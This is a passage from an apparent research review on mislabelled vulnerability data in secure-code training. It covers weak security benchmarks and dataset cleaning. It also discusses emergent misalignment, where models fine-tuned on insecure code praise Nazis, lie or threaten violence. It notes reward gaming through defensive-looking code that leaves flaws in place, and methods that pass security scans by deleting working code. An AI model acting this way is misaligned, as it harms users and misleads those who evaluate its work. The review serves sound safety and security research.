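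The two amounts differ greatly. If a 100-token program contains a serious flaw and ten tokens that the teacher marks as secure, the marked tokens add 2.0 to the reward in total and the flaw subtracts 0.2. The code model could therefore increase its reward by adding defensive-looking code without removing the flaw. Quan and colleagues also use an ordinary reward model, which might counteract this.

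Mined labels matter less here because the teacher judges the new code directly. They still affect the tasks, which come from PrimeVul, and the fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's knowledge of security limits the quality of the training. The teacher's mistakes may also be systematic, since one model judges every program.

They tested the parts of the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (the CWEval scores are for C and C++ only):

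| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three benchmarks, while token rewards made it better. The improvement may come from the finer rewards or just from the judgement of a much larger model. To separate these explanations, Quan and colleagues would have had to give the same teacher's verdict as a single reward for the whole program.

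## Can security benchmarks reveal the damage?

Wrong training labels may lead a code model to write insecure code, or code that does not work. A benchmark can reveal this harm only if its score falls when the code gets worse. Most published security scores come from a static analyser, usually CodeQL, and they can stay high in either case.

### How the usual score works

Each test scenario gives the model the beginning of a program whose completion is likely to contain one known weakness. In one of SVEN's scenarios, the program has a list of three numbers and reads a position from the user, and the model has to write the code that returns the number at that position. A vulnerable completion checks that the position is not too high but does not check whether it is negative. The model completes each scenario 25 times for SVEN and 100 times for SafeCoder, and CodeQL checks the completions for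 that scenario's weakness.

This method is still in use. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, write the score as

security rate = *N*_secure ÷ (*N*_total − *N*_uncompilable − *N*_duplicate)

Suppose a model writes 25 programs, of which six do not compile and three are copies. If CodeQL passes 14 of the other 16, the security rate is 87.5%, although only 14 of the 25 attempts produced a distinct program that passed. If noisy training data made the model write more code that does not compile, the rate might not change, because the calculation excludes those programs.

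Researchers usually use a separate benchmark, such as HumanEval, whose tasks have little to do with security, to measure whether the model's code works. Nobody then checks whether the programs that CodeQL passed meet the prompt's requirements.

### Flaws that analysers miss

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested the same programs for both security and functionality. It covered SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't change the model's weights. CodeGuard+ steers which tokens the model chooses as it writes, and PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until a scanner finds no vulnerabilities. The tasks came from the Python collections BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and SecCodePLT+ (1,201). Three analysers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit, scanned each program for vulnerabilities, and unit tests checked whether it worked.

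The analysers disagreed widely. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Dai and colleagues then checked a random sample of programs by hand, this time from the model Mistral with SVEN on SecCodePLT+. They also tried two large language models as judges:

| Judge | Insecure programs found, out of 21 | Secure programs wrongly flagged, out of 21 |
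|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL would have given this sample a security rate of 95%, when only half of the programs were secure. (The paper mentions 44 programs, but its counts add up to 42.) The language models were no better, because they flagged almost every program.

Some of the missed flaws may be debatable. In another example from the paper, the task is to write a function that runs a user-supplied backup script. Dai and colleagues count running the script unchecked as command injection, but any program that does the task has to run it.

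Missed flaws also shrink the measured differences between models. If an analyser finds a share *d* of insecure programs and never raises a false alarm, the reported security rate is 1 − *d* × (true share of insecure programs). Suppose a model trained on clean data writes insecure code 20% of the time and one trained on noisy data does so 40% of the time. With *d* at 2 out of 21, their scores would be 98% and 96%.

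The value of *d* varies greatly between benchmarks. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured it for Semgrep and Bandit, two analysers that look for known patterns in code. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs from three models failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. The results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

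| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Recall of the analysers | Precision of the analysers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern that a rule could match. RiskyPy contains only tasks on which these analysers had flagged a model's solution, so high recall there is unsurprising. But the warnings barely distinguish secure programs from insecure ones, because the analysers flagged 90% of all working programs. RiskyPy's security verdicts are also less certain than the others, because they come from a language model, and two human experts who checked 50 programs agreed with each other on only 66% of them.

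The experiment did not include CodeQL, which might have found more of the flaws because it can follow data from one function to another. CodeQL probably does much better on SVEN's and SafeCoder's own scenarios than on Dai and colleagues' sample, because those scenarios invite flaws that CodeQL has queries for.

### Broken code that counts as secure

In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had to write a program that creates files of random numbers. The first version worked but let an attacker write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the import lines and the function header, which would pass any security scan.

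To find out how common this is, Dai and colleagues looked at the programs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite originally got working but insecure on BigCodeBench. There were about 146 of them, judging by the published percentages. Many became "secure" under the four methods but stopped working:

| Method | Became "secure" but stopped working | Of these, vulnerable code simply removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 (47%) | 75% |
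| SafeCoder | 20 (14%) | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 (21%) | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 (43%) | 92% |

The right-hand column covers only programs that stopped working, so it does not show what share of all security gains came from deleting code. A quarter of SafeCoder's 20 cases still contained a flaw that the analysers had missed. SVEN also broke 59% of the programs that were already working and secure, and SafeCoder broke 28%.

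A joint score avoids this problem by counting a program only if it both works and has no detected flaw. On BigCodeBench, every method except CodeGuard+ lowered the original models' joint scores. CodeGuard+ had an advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its instructions based on the flaws the analysers had found in each original program. PromSec raised GPT-3.5's security rate, as measured by Bandit, from 75% to 85%, but lowered its joint score from 32% to 24%.

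*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that a strict joint score hides partial progress, since a program that fails one test out of ten scores the same as an empty one. Dai and colleagues therefore also report a softer score, SAFE:

SAFE = *s* × (e^*c* − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

Here *s* is 1 for a secure program and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the share of unit tests the program passes. A secure program that passes half of its tests scores 0.38. The choice of score can reverse a result. For GPT-4o on SecCodePLT+, PromSec lowered the strict joint score from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised SAFE from 0.107 to 0.123. The strict scores are low partly because GPT-4o solved only 9% of the tasks. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but a language model wrote the unit tests, so some of the tests may be wrong.

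Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found even larger gaps using CodeSecEval, the benchmark that includes SecEvalPlus. Its unit tests check both function and security:

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | According to Bandit | According to GPT-4o | Passed the unit tests | Published joint score | Did not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
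| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 15.5% | 60.0% |

The published joint scores cannot be right as defined. They should count only programs that pass all three analysers and the unit tests, so they cannot be higher than the share that passed the unit tests alone. The true joint scores are therefore at most 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, which makes the gap to CodeQL's figures even wider.

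CodeQL's percentages look lower here than in the original papers because Tessa and colleagues include attempts that produced no code in the total. SafeCoder produced a program in 73.4% of attempts, and about 88% of those programs passed CodeQL's checks. That is close to the 89% to 93% that SafeCoder's developers reported, even though hardly any of the programs passed the unit tests.

The comparison does not include the same models without these methods, so the low scores do not show that the methods made the models worse. SVEN's underlying models are also old and weak, and would probably have failed many of the tasks anyway.

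### One tool that selects the data and scores the model

For SafeCoder, He and colleagues used CodeQL both to select training pairs and to score the trained models. They also adapted 42 of their 60 test scenarios from examples in CodeQL's own repository. If a commit labeled as a fix merely hid a flaw from CodeQL, the model learns to write the flaw in a form CodeQL misses, and the wrong label raises the model's score.

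This affects only the part of SafeCoder's data that CodeQL selected, but later methods rely on analysers too. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, HexaCoder builds its training pairs with CodeQL, and localized preference optimization refines its pairs with CodeQL and Bandit. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) filters its examples with CodeQL and SonarQube. If researchers score these models with the same tools, the evaluation will tend to miss the errors that the filters missed.

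How much this inflates SafeCoder's score is unknown, but an experiment by Lunghi and colleagues shows how large the effect can be in a related setting. They gave models an analyser's warnings during generation or revision, without any training. On RiskyPy, this significantly raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no warnings in all 12 comparisons. The share that worked and were secure according to the benchmark's own judge rose significantly in only two. In one case, for Qwen2.5-72B, the first share rose from 19.2% to 48.9% while the second fell from 34.7% to 30.1%.

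### Tests that attack the program

Newer benchmarks run the generated code. CWEval, which Quan and colleagues used to test PrimeVul+, has 119 tasks. In each, the model must write a function that involves a security risk not mentioned in the task. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), each task has one test for whether the code works, another for whether it is secure, and two reference solutions, one that works but is insecure and one that passes both tests.

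A functional test for the `load_name` function from the section on duplicates could send an ordinary packet and check the saved name. A security test could send a packet whose stated length exceeds the 32-byte buffer and check whether the program writes past the end of the buffer. An empty function would fail the first test, and a function with a useless length check would fail the second.

A test of this kind has an advantage over an analyser because its result does not depend on what the code looks like. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found generated programs that appeared to follow the right security principle but were still open to attack, and others that blocked the attack by an unexpected method. A pattern-matching tool could easily misjudge both.

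But attack tests also miss flaws. *MACGen* (2026) points out that CWEval tries to trigger one vulnerability per task, so a program may pass despite having a different flaw. It may even have the intended flaw, if the test's inputs don't trigger it. CWEval is also so small that one task is worth 0.8 percentage points, and a difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

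A security test can mislead if nobody also checks that the program works. In BaxBench, models write complete web servers, which must accept connections from outside their container. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this as a risk, and in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, so the attacks could no longer reach the server. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of servers that the attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that both worked and were secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

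Tests can also reject secure code that their makers did not foresee. In *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced CodeSecEval, annotators checked each set of tests against one secure and one insecure solution. They left out five tasks that had several very different secure solutions, but a model may still find unforeseen secure solutions to the remaining tasks. Some of the 62% to 87% of programs that failed SecEvalPlus's security tests may therefore have been secure.

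*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes a more thorough check of a benchmark with 145 tasks. Its makers tried each attack on the vulnerable version, the repaired version and a different secure implementation. For each task, they also wrote a program that refuses every request and checked that it failed the functional tests. All 145 programs failed, but only after they strengthened the tests for six tasks. The benchmark accepted the different secure implementation in 143 cases, so it rarely rejects an unusual but correct solution.

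### Does the case for cleaner data survive?

SVEN's and SafeCoder's original scores still show that training reduced the kinds of flaws CodeQL recognises in code written for short test scenarios. They do not show that the resulting programs work, and the size of the gains does not carry over to joint tests of function and security. In Quan and colleagues' CWEval results, SafeCoder lowered the joint score and PrimeVul+ raised it. Security fine-tuning can therefore improve joint scores, but a good CodeQL score does not predict that it will.

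SVEN's comparison of 803 reviewed pairs with 15,207 unreviewed ones relied on CodeQL and HumanEval. Nobody appears to have repeated it with tests that check whether the same program is both correct and secure.

The original test probably ranked the two models correctly for the weaknesses it covered. CodeQL scored both models, so if it missed the same share of flaws in each model's code, the misses made the gap look smaller than it was. The model trained on unreviewed data also did worse on HumanEval, which suggests that it wrote more broken programs. CodeQL tends to pass broken programs, which would raise that model's security score, but its score was still lower.

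The size of the advantage is much less certain, because the reviewed pairs also matched the tested weaknesses more closely. On other weaknesses, the advantage could shrink or reverse.

*Taught by the Flawed* (2025) comes closest to a repeat. It trained two small models, one on a full dataset and the other on a version curated for security, and tested each on five security-related prompts. The model trained on curated data did marginally better on security, but both models' answers were mostly incorrect, so their security could not be judged reliably for most of the prompts.

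## Could mislabelled insecure code make a model misbehave more broadly?

A model trained on deliberately insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Mined datasets contain some vulnerable functions labelled "secure", so training on them could in principle cause the same problem. No experiment appears to have shown this for mined label noise, and the one team found to have trained a model on mined vulnerable code saw almost no emergent misalignment.

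### The original experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a vulnerability. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

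*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The original team suggested that intent explains the difference, because a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a class, but supplying it unasked and without a warning looks malicious.

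In these experiments, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting results, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the eight questions, they measured 7.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code.

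Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The difference in rates between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code is more reliable than any single rate.

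Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose a likely mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad code or bad advice, and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active. In ordinary text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a malicious character would be more likely to write the training answers, so amplifying that character lowers the training loss but also brings out its other behaviour. If so, wrong labels would cause broader misbehaviour only if they made the training data look like such a character's work.

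### How many bad examples does it take?

Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code in different proportions, always with 6,000 examples in total. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code was insecure. Only 25% was enough when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature was more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's answers still looked normal.

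Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed the original insecure code with harmless chat. They tested the models with ordinary questions, then with the same questions under a coding system prompt, which tells the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string:

| Prompt | Insecure share of training data | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
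| Ordinary | Every mixture up to 90% | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Coding system prompt | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding system prompt | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training examples is called conditional misalignment. Some appeared even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Under the coding prompt, cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. The teaching control was also less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

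In these mixtures, all of the insecure examples were code and the harmless ones were chat, so a coding context reliably indicated bad behaviour. In a mined dataset, by contrast, nearly everything is code, and most of the "secure" examples are presumably sound. The mixture of secure and insecure code is a closer match, and it took far more bad examples to produce visible misalignment. However, that test used only ordinary prompts, so it could have missed conditional misalignment.

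Clean examples can make bad ones more harmful if some feature distinguishes the two. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and mislabelled as 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Before this addition, the model could learn to predict 7 from the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. Afterwards, the same shapes also appeared with their correct labels, so the patch was what distinguished the pictures labelled 7.

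They found a similar effect with misalignment. The bad examples were answers that exploited a grading rule, under a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. After Qwen3-8B was trained on these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. When these examples were only 20% of the data and the rest were clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7%.

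Mined errors cluster, so they might also have a marker. If most of the vulnerable functions labelled "secure" came from one project, that project's naming style could serve the same purpose as the white patch. Errors scattered evenly across projects would give the model no such cue.

### Large models and long training

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and about threatening the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

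Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one run, including the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, so size alone doesn't guarantee the effect. The correlation between size and misalignment (0.67) was calculated from only 13 models, and the size used for GPT-4o (200 billion parameters) is an estimate.

This suggests a low risk for the far smaller models that SVEN and SafeCoder trained. But the threshold may apply only to insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice.

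Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the broader misbehaviour to overtraining, or training that continues after the model has learned the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples, with no significant loss of alignment. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they couldn't inspect, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

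The evidence that overtraining causes misalignment is weaker outside code. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, typically before they had learned 40% of the task, and early stopping never prevented this without a substantial loss of skill. Early stopping may also hide some misalignment, since the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

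### Tracing the harm to individual examples

If bad examples do make a model misaligned, developers need to find them. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, which describe how training on one example would change the model's weights. Training on an insecure program might change the weights in a similar direction to training on a threat of violence, even though the two have little text in common.

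Full gradients are too large to store for every example. The method therefore uses only the last four blocks of the network, and approximates the gradient in each layer ℓ by two short lists of numbers, *u* and *v*. The similarity between a training example and a harmful answer is

*s* = Σ (*u*ₗ · *u*′ₗ)(*v*ₗ · *v*′ₗ)

where *u*′ and *v*′ belong to the harmful answer and the sum runs over the layers. An example's final score is its average similarity to a set of harmful answers that the misaligned model gave to non-coding questions.

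The team scored the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs from the original experiment. The table gives the AUROC for ranking insecure programs above secure ones, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model that computes the gradients | After insecure-code training | Before it | After it, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.865 | 0.431 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.604 | 0.552 | 0.247 |

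The method worked well for Mistral and poorly for Qwen. With Mistral's harmful answers, Qwen's ranking was worse than chance, usually placing secure code above insecure code. Before becoming misaligned, neither model could rank the programs well, so this version is more useful for investigating a failure than for preventing one.

Suppose 5% of a dataset's "secure" examples are insecure and a developer discards the 20% of examples with the highest scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this would remove about 73% of the insecure examples at Mistral's accuracy but only 31% at Qwen's. Discarding the same number at random would remove 20%. In every case, most of the discarded examples would be secure.

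In related work that needed no misaligned model, Reddy and colleagues used a small, unmodified Qwen model to compare 939,343 general training examples with known unsafe answers, and removed the closest 20%. Three models trained on the rest were less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack. For one of them, the attack succeeded 37% of the time instead of 48%. This tests whether models resist harmful requests, though, and emergent misalignment appears without any such request. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses a different method, combining gradients with directions in a model's internal activity that represent traits such as an "evil" persona.

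### A test on mined code

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, and separately on 6,000 secure ones. They chose the vulnerable functions that GPT-4o judged most insecure, but PrimeVul has fewer than 7,000 of them, so the selection can't have been very strict. Because the dataset contains no requests, GPT-4o wrote one for each function.

Across this and several other human-written datasets, models gave misaligned answers only when they also gave incoherent ones. Once the team excluded models that were too incoherent, the misalignment rate was below 1% for every dataset. Harmful datasets scored only slightly and inconsistently worse than harmless ones, and PrimeVul's vulnerable code did not strongly activate the toxic persona feature. All the PrimeVul answers in this test were labelled vulnerable, so the result is good evidence that a few scattered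 errors would not have a large effect.

This doesn't settle the question. Models became incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps, so those that met the coherence threshold had presumably received little training, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code appears late in training. The published results also don't include tests with a coding system prompt, under which misalignment might have appeared.

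Human authorship may explain the weak effect. Vetter and colleagues note that language models wrote every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. Training on human-written web documents they collected about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same content did. The question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing could be responsible. Mined functions are human-written, but datasets such as PrimeVul+ replace the developers' fixes with a model's. If a model's fix failed, the dataset would present insecure, model-written code as a good answer, which is closer to the original experiment.

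The most common documented labelling error is marking a harmless function "vulnerable", which gives the model no insecure code to imitate. The reverse error, marking code "secure" when it still has a flaw, is more worrying, especially in fine-tuning without masks like SafeCoder's.

The subtlety of the flaws is less reassuring, because in the experiments with bad advice, Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. But those errors filled the whole dataset. A few flawed functions among thousands of sound ones need not suggest malice, since honest programmers also make occasional mistakes.

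### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would start with mined functions whose flaws and repairs have been confirmed by running the program. They would build training sets of equal size from the same requests, varying only the share of "secure" answers that are really the vulnerable version, for example 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 100%. One series would spread the flawed answers across all projects, and another would take them from a single project. A third would use a model's rewrites of the same functions, to test whether authorship matters. A control would replace the flawed answers with irrelevant refactorings, which are also label errors but don't teach insecure coding.

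Some of the models should have more than 200 billion parameters. Each model should be trained several times and tested at intermediate steps. The test prompts should include ordinary questions, coding prompts and prompts that imitate the project with the flawed answers.

Domingues and colleagues' EMERGE benchmark would suit this measurement. It tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares most of its harmful datasets with harmless ones built from the same prompts. It leaves out test questions from the training domain, such as requests for malware after training on insecure code. It also measures capability, coherence and refusals separately.

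The test would need many answers because the effect may be small. With eight questions and 100 answers to each, a misalignment rate of 0.4% is about three misaligned answers. Ten answers to each of EMERGE's 3,202 items would produce about 128. If misalignment rose above the controls when 1% or 5% of the training answers were flawed, ordinary label noise could plausibly cause it. If it appeared only when most of the training answers were flawed, mined datasets would pose little risk of this kind.

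## Which ways of cleaning the data work, and what do they cost?

Several cleaning methods produce datasets in which about nine out of ten "vulnerable" labels are right. These methods differ less in accuracy than in how much data they discard and how much they cost. Some rely on people reading the code, and others apply fixed rules, ask a language model or run the program. Another option is to keep the doubtful labels and either mark them as doubtful or train the model in a way that limits the harm they do.

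### Checking by hand

Manual checking can be very accurate if reviewers spend enough time on each function. People checked both SVEN and Devign by hand, but Ding and colleagues found 94% of SVEN's labels correct and only 24% of Devign's. Devign's researchers had hurried through whole commits. To build SVEN, He and Vechev kept only 803 of the 15,207 pairs in their source data, though they rejected some of the others for reasons unrelated to label accuracy.

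Risse and colleagues needed more than 150 hours to read 300 functions carefully, or about half an hour each. At that pace, checking the 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul would take one person about 18,000 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Reproducing flaws by hand takes even longer. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities, about ten hours each. Manual checking is therefore practical for test sets and small training sets like SVEN, but not for the large collections that detectors usually train on.

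### Rules that drop uncertain functions

PrimeVul's two rules take almost no effort to apply, because a program needs only the commit and the CVE description. The first rule labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one the commit changed, and the second does so if the description identifies it. Ding and colleagues found the rules 86% and 92% accurate, respectively. VulValidate's audit confirmed 92.2% of PrimeVul's labels, which gives these figures some outside support.

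The rules also discard many correct labels. The zstd commit changed four functions, and its CVE description names no function or file, so the rules would drop all four, including `ZSTD_buildCTable`, which was vulnerable. VulValidate confirmed 10,561 of DiverseVul's labels, but PrimeVul has only 6,968 vulnerable functions, drawn from four datasets. So the rules must have dropped at least a third of the DiverseVul functions that VulValidate confirmed.

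The second rule also needs a CVE description, and *CleanVul* points out that most security fixes on GitHub do not have one.

### Asking a language model

*CleanVul* uses a filter called VulSifter to remove irrelevant changes from a set of 43,029 changed functions, which came from commits that a keyword search had identified as security fixes. Of 136 irrelevant changes examined in the paper, 41% were changes to tests and 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features. One commit had matched the search because its message contained the word "attack", but it concerned which towns players may attack in a computer game.

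VulSifter first removes functions whose names or file names identify them as tests. GPT-4 then reads the function before and after the change, the commit message and the other functions in the commit. It gives the change a score from 0 (unrelated to a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly a fix). Users can choose the lowest score they will accept:

| Lowest score kept | Functions kept | Correct labels | Estimated share of real fixes kept |
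|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43,029 | 28.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% | 93% |
| 2 | 16,277 | 57.7% | 76% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | 50% |

For a score of 2, the paper's table and text give different figures, and the one here comes from the text. The last column is calculated from the two before it. The main version of CleanVul uses a threshold of 3, so it loses about 40% of the real fixes.

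These accuracies are uncertain. CleanVul bases them on its own judgments of 487 changes, of which only about 90 would be expected to score 3 or more. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Without the test filter, 9,026 functions score at least 3, and 76.5% of them are correct. Removing 828 tests could raise this to 84% at most, but the published figure is 90.6%. The true accuracy of the whole dataset may therefore be somewhat lower.

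A filter's accuracy also depends on the model and the prompt. On a separate set of 775 changes, GPT-4 had an F1 of 82%, while four other models, including the newer GPT-4o, scored between 71% and 76%. GPT-4's F1 fell to 75% when it gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, and to 78% without the other functions in the commit as context. Current models would probably do better, but these differences suggest that developers should measure accuracy again whenever they change the model or the prompt.

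TitanVul, filtered by several language-model agents, has the highest reported label accuracy of these automatically cleaned datasets, at 94%. Li and colleagues also report that models trained on it were about 76% accurate on their BenchVul test, compared with 71% for SafeCoder's data, 69% for CleanVul and 64% for PrimeVul. As with BigVul's low score on the same test, part of the difference probably comes from coverage rather than label accuracy.

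### Running the program

ARVO is a collection of flaws that anyone can reproduce by running the original program. It starts from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects and saves the input that caused each crash. For each saved crash, ARVO's software works through four steps:

1. It rebuilds the old version of the program, with the libraries and tools of the time.
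2. It runs the saved input and checks that the program crashes.
3. It rebuilds the version that OSS-Fuzz lists as fixed and checks that the same input no longer causes a crash.
4. It tests versions in between, halving the range each time, until it finds the first commit at which the crash disappears.

The last step is necessary because OSS-Fuzz usually checks only once a day whether a flaw is gone. For one flaw in the image editor ImageMagick, the listed version had changed only the changelog, and the search for the real fix covered 14 commits.

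Mei and colleagues have reproduced 6,138 of 8,921 flaws so far. To measure how often ARVO identifies the right fix, they compared it with another list of fixes for 2,219 flaws that both cover. They then checked 100 cases by hand from each of three groups:

| Do the two lists name the same fix? | Share of the flaws | ARVO's fix was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 66.6% | 97 of 100 |
| Partly | 12.5% | 93 of 100 |
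| No | 20.9% | 63 of 100 |

Weighting each result by the size of its group gives an accuracy of 89.4%. The flaws on both lists come from simpler programs, with an average of 0.83 dependencies compared with 4.05 across all of ARVO, so accuracy on the rest may differ.

Most of the wrong fixes are changes that stop the crash without repairing the flaw. For example, developers may change the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. If the saved input no longer reaches the flaw, the crash disappears and ARVO records that commit as the fix. OSS-Fuzz makes similar mistakes. It recorded a README edit as the fix for one flaw that developers did not repair until almost two years later. Mei and colleagues also found more than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed but still crashed the latest version.

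ARVO's 89.4% accuracy applies to commits, not functions. Even a correct commit may contain unrelated edits, and only 54% of ARVO's distinct fixes changed a function listed in the crash report's call stack. Getting function labels from ARVO therefore requires another method to identify which of the changed functions was vulnerable.

VulValidate traces each failure to the labelled function. Zhang and Chen report that this took about 20 minutes of agent time per label and cost USD 60,000 in total, or about $1.70 per label and $9 per rejected label. The corrected datasets leave out the 8,520 labels (24%) that remained unresolved. ARVO mostly needs computing power. Its latest full rebuild took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores, or roughly 21 core-hours per reproduced flaw.

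Both methods need a failure that software can observe. ARVO includes only flaws in C and C++ that cause a crash, so it leaves out logic errors such as missing permission checks. Flaws that depend on precise timing are also hard to reproduce. In a trial on 100 Linux kernel bugs, 20 of the programs ran without crashing, typically because the bug was a race condition. VulValidate can also test for errors that do not cause a crash, but Zhang and Chen have applied it only to C and C++.

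### Tracing a flaw to its origin

Some datasets label the commit that introduced a flaw. These labels help find latent vulnerabilities because they show which earlier versions already contained the flaw. Software creates them by looking up which commit had last edited the lines that a fix changed.

This often leads to the wrong commit. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCONTEXTBENCH*, checked 307 candidate commits by hand against the full history of each project. They kept the 111 (36%) that met four criteria:

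- The flaw has a CVE record and a commit that fixes it.
- The flaw did not exist before the candidate commit.
- The commit changed the vulnerable code itself, and did not just rename, reformat or import it.
- An attacker could already reach the flaw at that point in the project's history.

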